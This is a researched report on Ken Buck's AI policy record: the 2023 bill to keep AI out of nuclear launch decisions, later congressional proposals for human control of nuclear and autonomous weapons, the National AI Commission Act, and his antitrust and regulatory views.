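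Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed the AI Guardrails Act in March. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Her office argued in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Buck's case lacked such an argument, which would still apply if machines became more reliable than people. The summary also leaves the launch decision "solely with the Commander in Chief", whereas Buck wanted "probably more than one" human to decide.

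In June the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted an NDAA for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association traces the ban to the 2023 effort by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck, and reports that Democrats wrote the AI language and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as the committee's first attempt at such regulation.

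Most of the language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Under the bill, the secretary of defense "may not use" AI for the decision to launch, which bans the use itself rather than spending on it. The bill allows exceptions that "another statute" provides. Buck would have little reason to object to that, since a president who wanted an exception would have to get it from Congress.

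The ban's scope is less certain. Coons and Reed probably meant only that a machine must not make the decision itself, because they also made it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI. But if an AI program tells the president that an attack is 95 per cent likely and he launches because of it, the Pentagon has arguably used AI "for the decision". That reading would protect people in posts like Petrov's, which the 2023 bill did not.

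The committee's draft is weaker on targeting than the bill Buck cosponsored, because it would let a machine choose the targets as long as a person decided to launch. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a ban on AI targeting of nuclear weapons in *S. 4656* (2026), but the committee left it out. Slotkin voted against the defence bill but claimed credit in her office's *Slotkin statement on voting no in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) for its guarantee that a human is "on the switch" for nuclear launches.

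In July, Don Beyer, who had cosponsored the 2023 bill with Buck, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act with Sara Jacobs and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. It would require human involvement whenever the military uses an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon in an intentionally lethal way, with an exemption for missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* notes that the Pentagon already has a policy on human judgment and that the bill would put the requirement into federal law. This extends Buck's argument for a law from nuclear launches to a much wider range of weapons.

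Any one of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" would be enough, so the required human involvement could be slight. But for the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This check resembles the independent radar data that helped Petrov, and the 2023 bill did not require one. Beyer also stated the point about responsibility more clearly than Buck had, saying that machines cannot "be held accountable for mistakes, war crimes, or catastrophic escalation" in a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

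The Senate committee's ban has the best chance of becoming law because it is already in a draft of the NDAA, but its progress has been slow. On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take up the defence bill (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a version that the full House had passed with one that only the committee had approved in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong limits on military AI into the final text.

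## Buck's work with Ted Lieu and his wider views on technology and government

Buck was the nuclear bill's only Republican cosponsor when Lieu introduced it. The final list of 25 House cosponsors in BillTrack50's *HR2894* (2023) includes five Republicans, but no Republican cosponsored the Senate version.

Three of the other four Republicans, Juan Ciscomani, Zachary Nunn and Marcus Molinaro, were in their first terms and came from closely fought districts, where working with Democrats can help a member win swing voters. Buck had a safe seat, so that motive probably mattered less to him. The bill drew support from a few Republicans and a wide range of Democrats, from Rashida Tlaib and Ilhan Omar on the party's left to Chrissy Houlahan and Seth Moulton, who are both military veterans.

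### Why Buck turned to AI

In August 2023 Buck said on Politico's technology podcast that he was concentrating on "those issues where I can develop bipartisan support". He had spent the previous Congress trying to curb the market power of Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, but Republicans now controlled the House and their leaders did not intend to take up his bills. "I want to be a champion, but I have to be realistic," he said, according to Politico's *House push to break up Silicon Valley giants is over, for now*. Politico advertised the episode as Buck "shifting focus to more viable issues, including artificial intelligence".

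This helps explain why AI took up so much of his time in 2023. It is weaker evidence of why he backed the nuclear bill, because he was speaking about his work in general, months after Lieu had recruited him for the bill. It also doesn't show that he was insincere, since members of Congress with limited time tend to pick, from the issues they care about, the ones where they might make progress. Buck didn't take up only easy causes either. He kept up his antitrust campaign after Republican leaders signalled in early 2022 that they would not advance it.

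But if he was looking for agreement, he had a reason to keep his case for the nuclear bill short. Arguments about humanitarian law might have put off other Republicans, whereas almost everyone wants to avoid nuclear accidents. This is a guess, as he never explained why he left such arguments out.

### The National AI Commission Act

On 20 June 2023, eight weeks after the nuclear bill, Lieu and Buck introduced a second bill on AI with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have created a commission of 20 experts to advise Congress and the president on how to regulate AI.

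Each party would have appointed ten members. The president would have picked eight, including four from lists supplied by the other party's leaders in Congress. The Democratic and Republican leaders in each chamber would have picked three members apiece. Members would have needed a background in computer science, civil society, industry or government, and no single background could have accounted for a majority.

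The commission would have had three main tasks:

- to review how federal agencies already oversaw AI, and whether they had the capacity to do it;
- to recommend any new government structures needed for the job; and
- to develop binding rules based on risk, which would separate uses of AI with unacceptable risks from those with high, limited or minimal ones.

*The National AI Commission Act* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, notes that the last of these mirrors the European Union's AI Act.

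Buck gave his reason in a 2023 press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*. He wanted lawmakers to hear from experts before the government acted. He said AI held "tremendous opportunity" but might also pose a great risk to national security.

Two days later, Buck spoke on a panel with Lieu at Georgetown Law. By Mintz's account, he expected companies to "figure out how to innovate" and thought lawmakers only had to make sure the results did not "infringe on our rights", though he did not specify which rights. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of other countries, and he predicted that Americans would use much of their AI "to counter the evil that will come from other places" and from within the country. Mintz connects that remark with the bill's aim of keeping AI in line with American values, but it sounds more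 like an argument for using AI in defence and policing. Either way, Buck was not hostile to AI, even for security purposes, which fits his statement in April that military AI can be appropriate.

The bill did not include some of what Buck wanted from the commission. He told Fox News Digital that Congress should pass the bill quickly but "take our time in putting the commission together" (Elkind, 2023, *GOP Rep. Ken Buck warns Congress is 'behind' on AI*). The bill allowed 45 days for all 20 appointments. He also wanted the commission to last long enough to see some results of new laws and regulations. Its main report would have come about a year after the last appointment, with a follow-up a year later, and the commission would have closed within 30 days of the follow-up. For the follow-up to cover the results of a new law, Congress would have had to pass the law and agencies apply it in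 the year between the two reports. That is fast for Congress, which Buck described in the same interview as "intended to act slow".

Buck denied to Politico that he was using the commission to put off action, a common complaint about commissions. Other members were busy with disputes over investigations into Donald Trump and Hunter Biden, and he thought AI needed people with "the time and focus" to deal with it. The bill supports his denial because it called for proposals on urgent matters within the first six months, though Congress could have ignored all of them.

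The House never voted on the bill, which stayed in the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB4223* (2023) lists ten cosponsors, five from each party, with Buck, Nunn and Molinaro among the Republicans. Republicans made up a fifth of the nuclear bill's cosponsors. Republicans may have found it easier to support a study than a restriction on the Pentagon, or the sponsors may have recruited members in bipartisan pairs.

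### Why ban one use now and study the rest?

Buck wanted Congress to hear from experts before acting on AI, yet he had already cosponsored a ban on one use of it. He did not explain how these positions were consistent, but Lieu did. In The Washington Post's *Lawmakers propose 'blue-ribbon' AI commission* (2023), Lieu said Congress should hold off on "overarching legislation" until the commission reported, but could meanwhile legislate in "discrete areas" such as national security. The commission bill included a statement that Congress remained free to pass other AI laws in the meantime.

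Lieu worried that Congress could not yet define what a general AI law would regulate. The nuclear bill mostly avoided that problem because its funding ban relied on the Pentagon's existing definition of an autonomous weapons system and did not need a definition of AI.

On nuclear launch decisions, Congress also already had the kind of expert advice Buck wanted. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had asked for a statement of policy, and Buck and Lieu went further in the same direction by proposing a spending ban. No commission had given comparable advice on questions such as how to license chatbots.

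A mistake in a general law could also have damaged an industry that Buck wanted to keep ahead of the rest of the world. The nuclear ban restricted only the government, and no company would have lost customers because of it.

Buck had also supported a narrow restriction, for reasons of national security, on the government's own use of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. He introduced a bill to remove it from government devices more than a year before Congress passed a similar measure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Key Republican* (2023). He said the app was healthy as a competitor to Facebook but dangerous because of how an adversary was using it.

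The weak point is that the nuclear ban did not cover how far officers should rely on AI to judge whether an attack is real. That question is much harder than whether a machine should launch missiles by itself, which few people need a commission to answer. Expert study would have helped most with the harder question, but neither bill specifically called for it.

### Where Buck and Lieu disagreed

Lieu and Buck agreed on the nuclear bill but disagreed about much else in AI policy. Their differences appear in FedScoop's *Reps. Buck and Lieu*, which reports separate interviews with them from summer 2023.

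Buck and Lieu differed on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that Joe Biden's White House had published. Lieu strongly favoured it. Buck said it had "some woke items that won't find support across partisan lines", though he also found "salvageable items" in it, in the EU's AI Act and in a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Buck did not say which items in the blueprint he considered woke. The most likely candidate is the principle that people should be protected from discrimination by algorithms. Lieu spoke about that at length and worried about facial recognition that is less accurate for people with darker skin and about bias in loan approvals. FedScoop does not quote Buck on discrimination, so his disagreement with Lieu about it is an inference from one remark about the blueprint.

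Another of the five principles is that people should have human alternatives to automated systems. This resembles Buck's rule for nuclear weapons, but applies to matters such as benefits or job applications. He did not say whether he thought this principle was salvageable. If he objected to it, he would have needed to explain why a human should decide only in the gravest cases. He could have answered with his point about accidents, because a missile launch, unlike most mistakes about benefits, cannot be corrected.

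Lieu's ranking of AI risks helps explain how he and Buck could work together, since they cooperated on the gravest danger, where party politics mattered least. At Georgetown, according to *Rep. Lieu On AI* (2023) from the conservative site NewsBusters, Lieu set aside harmless AI, such as a smart toaster, and sorted the rest by the damage it could do. He said some AI could destroy the world, giving nuclear weaponry as an example, and some could kill a person, like a self-driving car that malfunctions. He thought AI that harms society through discrimination was the hardest to regulate.

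They also answered differently when FedScoop asked how to encourage innovation. Lieu wanted more public money for research centres and for grants on AI safety, risks and innovation. Buck wanted to prevent any one company from controlling the market. "I want to make sure we have five or six major generative AI competitors," he said. The two answers differ in emphasis but are compatible, and Buck did not reject public funding in the interview.

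Lieu and Buck also had somewhat different ideas about whose expertise the commission needed. Lieu spoke of bringing together civil society, government, industry and labour. Buck hoped it would include people from "trusted groups like the Bull Moose project" and American Compass, both on the political right. With ten seats for each party, the commission could have included people from all these groups, though perhaps it would have been less united as a result.

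### Antitrust for a free-market conservative

Buck's interest in competition came from his fight with large technology companies, which had made him an unusual Republican well before he took up AI. In an April 2022 interview with ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he called himself a "free-market Republican" and said that "the less government interference, the better". He admitted that this belief conflicted with his support for new antitrust laws.

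Buck argued that some companies had grown so large that "the market can no longer make the adjustments that need to be made". He thought government then had to restore competition so that the market could make those adjustments itself. At a Heritage Foundation event in January 2023, he said that "if you don't have a market, you can't have a free market". Broadband Breakfast reported that he gave the example of Google, which he said handled 94 per cent of online searches in the United States.

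Buck also believed that the large platforms threatened free speech. He argued this in his book *Crushed* (2023), writing that their behaviour was shrinking both "the marketplace of ideas and the marketplace of commerce". Personal conviction also played a part. He told ProMarket that the companies were "lying, cheating, and stealing" and described himself as "really a prosecutor pretending to be a Congressman".

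Buck's main partner on antitrust was David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee. After a 16-month investigation of the tech industry, the subcommittee's members announced five bipartisan bills in June 2021, according to Pramila Jayapal's office's *Jayapal and Lawmakers Release Anti-Monopoly Agenda* (2021). In a statement that day, included in Tech Policy Press' *Documents*, Buck accused the companies of abusing their dominance "to crush competitors, censor speech, and control how we see and understand the world".

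The most important of the bills would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products over rivals'. Buck sponsored a smaller bill to let state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts where they filed them. The House Judiciary Committee approved all six bills, according to *Reining In Big Tech*, a page from Cicilline's office.

Buck told ProMarket that the bill on favouritism would probably reach the House floor by August 2022, but it and the other stronger bills never became law. The House instead passed a more modest package that raised the fees for large mergers, required companies to disclose foreign subsidies and included Buck's bill on state cases. "This is not a Democrat bill and this is not a Republican bill," he said on the floor, in remarks that Joe Neguse's office published. Cicilline left Congress in May 2023, shortly after Buck began working with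 Lieu on AI.

In Colorado Public Radio's story in The Durango Herald, Buck said that government had failed to oversee Big Tech while "two or three giants" grew rich and stifled innovation. To avoid repeating this with AI, he wanted competition from the start, so that companies would be "competing for the best outcomes".

Buck's argument for having five or six competitors assumes that the best product wins. Competition can also push companies to release AI systems before testing them properly, and five or six rivals might feel that pressure more than two. Buck did not discuss this risk; his argument was about prices, innovation and speech, not how to keep dangerous systems safe. He also gave no reason for choosing five or six over some other number.

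### Why Buck opposed a single AI regulator

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to Congress that a new federal agency license large AI models. Buck opposed the idea, telling FedScoop that a single agency would be "too easy to be captured by an outside group". He preferred to spread oversight across the government.

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A single agency gives lobbyists one target, and a licensing agency is especially attractive because established companies can press for conditions that new rivals can't afford to meet. Buck's fear of capture therefore fits his wish for more competitors. That fear goes back to at least 2022, when he told ProMarket that putting the technology platforms under a commission, as Congress had once done with railroads, would be "a huge mistake".

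On the other hand, several agencies may each lack staff who understand AI, and a company that can't capture all of them may still avoid oversight in areas that none of them covers. FedScoop notes that Google, like Buck, wanted to divide oversight among agencies, while Microsoft and OpenAI favoured a single regulator. Buck was a fierce critic of Google and had not adopted its position as a favour. Still, Google's preference is a little awkward for his argument that divided oversight would protect the public from powerful companies, since Google is one of the most powerful in the industry.

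Lieu seemed more open to a new agency. Georgetown Law's *A Conversation on AI Regulation* (2023) describes his earlier op-ed as a call for a commission that would advise on how to structure one. The commission bill left open whether to create an agency, and Lieu and Buck both said this was deliberate. Buck was therefore leading a bill that might have led to a recommendation he opposed.

Buck distrusted a market with a single dominant company and an industry with a single regulator, and he wanted "probably more than one" human to decide on a nuclear launch. He never connected these views himself, and the parallel fails on the most important point, because he did not propose to end the president's sole authority to order a launch.

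### What Congress got wrong about the internet

Buck often compared AI with the early internet. He told Fox News Digital that Congress took a few years to decide what it wanted to do about the internet, and that its mistake was that members "didn't follow up every year on how to make it even better". He said they could have avoided some of the problems that appeared two decades later if they had learned from the first five or six years. He thought Congress was already behind on AI and hoped it would not pass one law and then say "We did it".

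He also objected when Congress left regulating technology to judges. At the Heritage Foundation he complained about waiting for the courts "to create something over the next 30 years". By April 2024 the government's antitrust cases against Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the courts, and he told Axios this was ironic because Republicans always say that Congress should make the laws and courts should stay out of it. Congress had refused to act, he said, so judges had to apply laws more than a century old to technology that changes every day.

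This is close to his argument that the nuclear rule should be a law, because in both cases he wanted Congress to decide rather than another branch of government. But the nuclear ban was supposed to be permanent, and its value lay in being hard to change, while for AI in general he wanted lawmakers to return to the subject year after year. Both approaches could be right, since companies change their products constantly and the reasons for keeping a human in charge of a nuclear launch change slowly, if at all. Still, his advice about following up would suit the nuclear bill too, because if Congress had passed it in 2023, members would have had good reason to check every few years whether its definitions still covered the systems the Pentagon was building.

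### After Congress

In the same Axios interview, a month after he left Congress, Buck made his clearest statement on AI since his resignation. He said that "legislation is very important," that "there is regulation that's necessary," and that Congress should not repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with the internet. He did not say what regulation he meant, and the published interview, which Axios had edited for length, has nothing about nuclear weapons.

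He was more specific about competition. He still blamed the leaders of both parties for the failure of the antitrust bills, and said the industry's lobbying, though huge, had not been the deciding factor. Two years earlier he had put more weight on money from the technology companies. He rejected his fellow Republicans' claim that Lina Khan, who then ran the Federal Trade Commission, had overstepped her authority. He called antitrust a passion and said he would keep promoting competition in technology.

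AI has since largely dropped out of his published work. Buck's op-eds for the Washington Examiner between June 2024 and August 2025 covered subjects such as elections, crime in Washington and the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. He still wrote about corporate power, in a November 2025 column distributed by Creators on regulators and the sale of Warner Bros. Discovery. Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news site, lists twelve of his columns from April to July 2026, mostly on government spending and socialism and none of them about AI. During those months, Slotkin's bill and the Senate committee's draft brought a ban on AI nuclear launches back before Congress.
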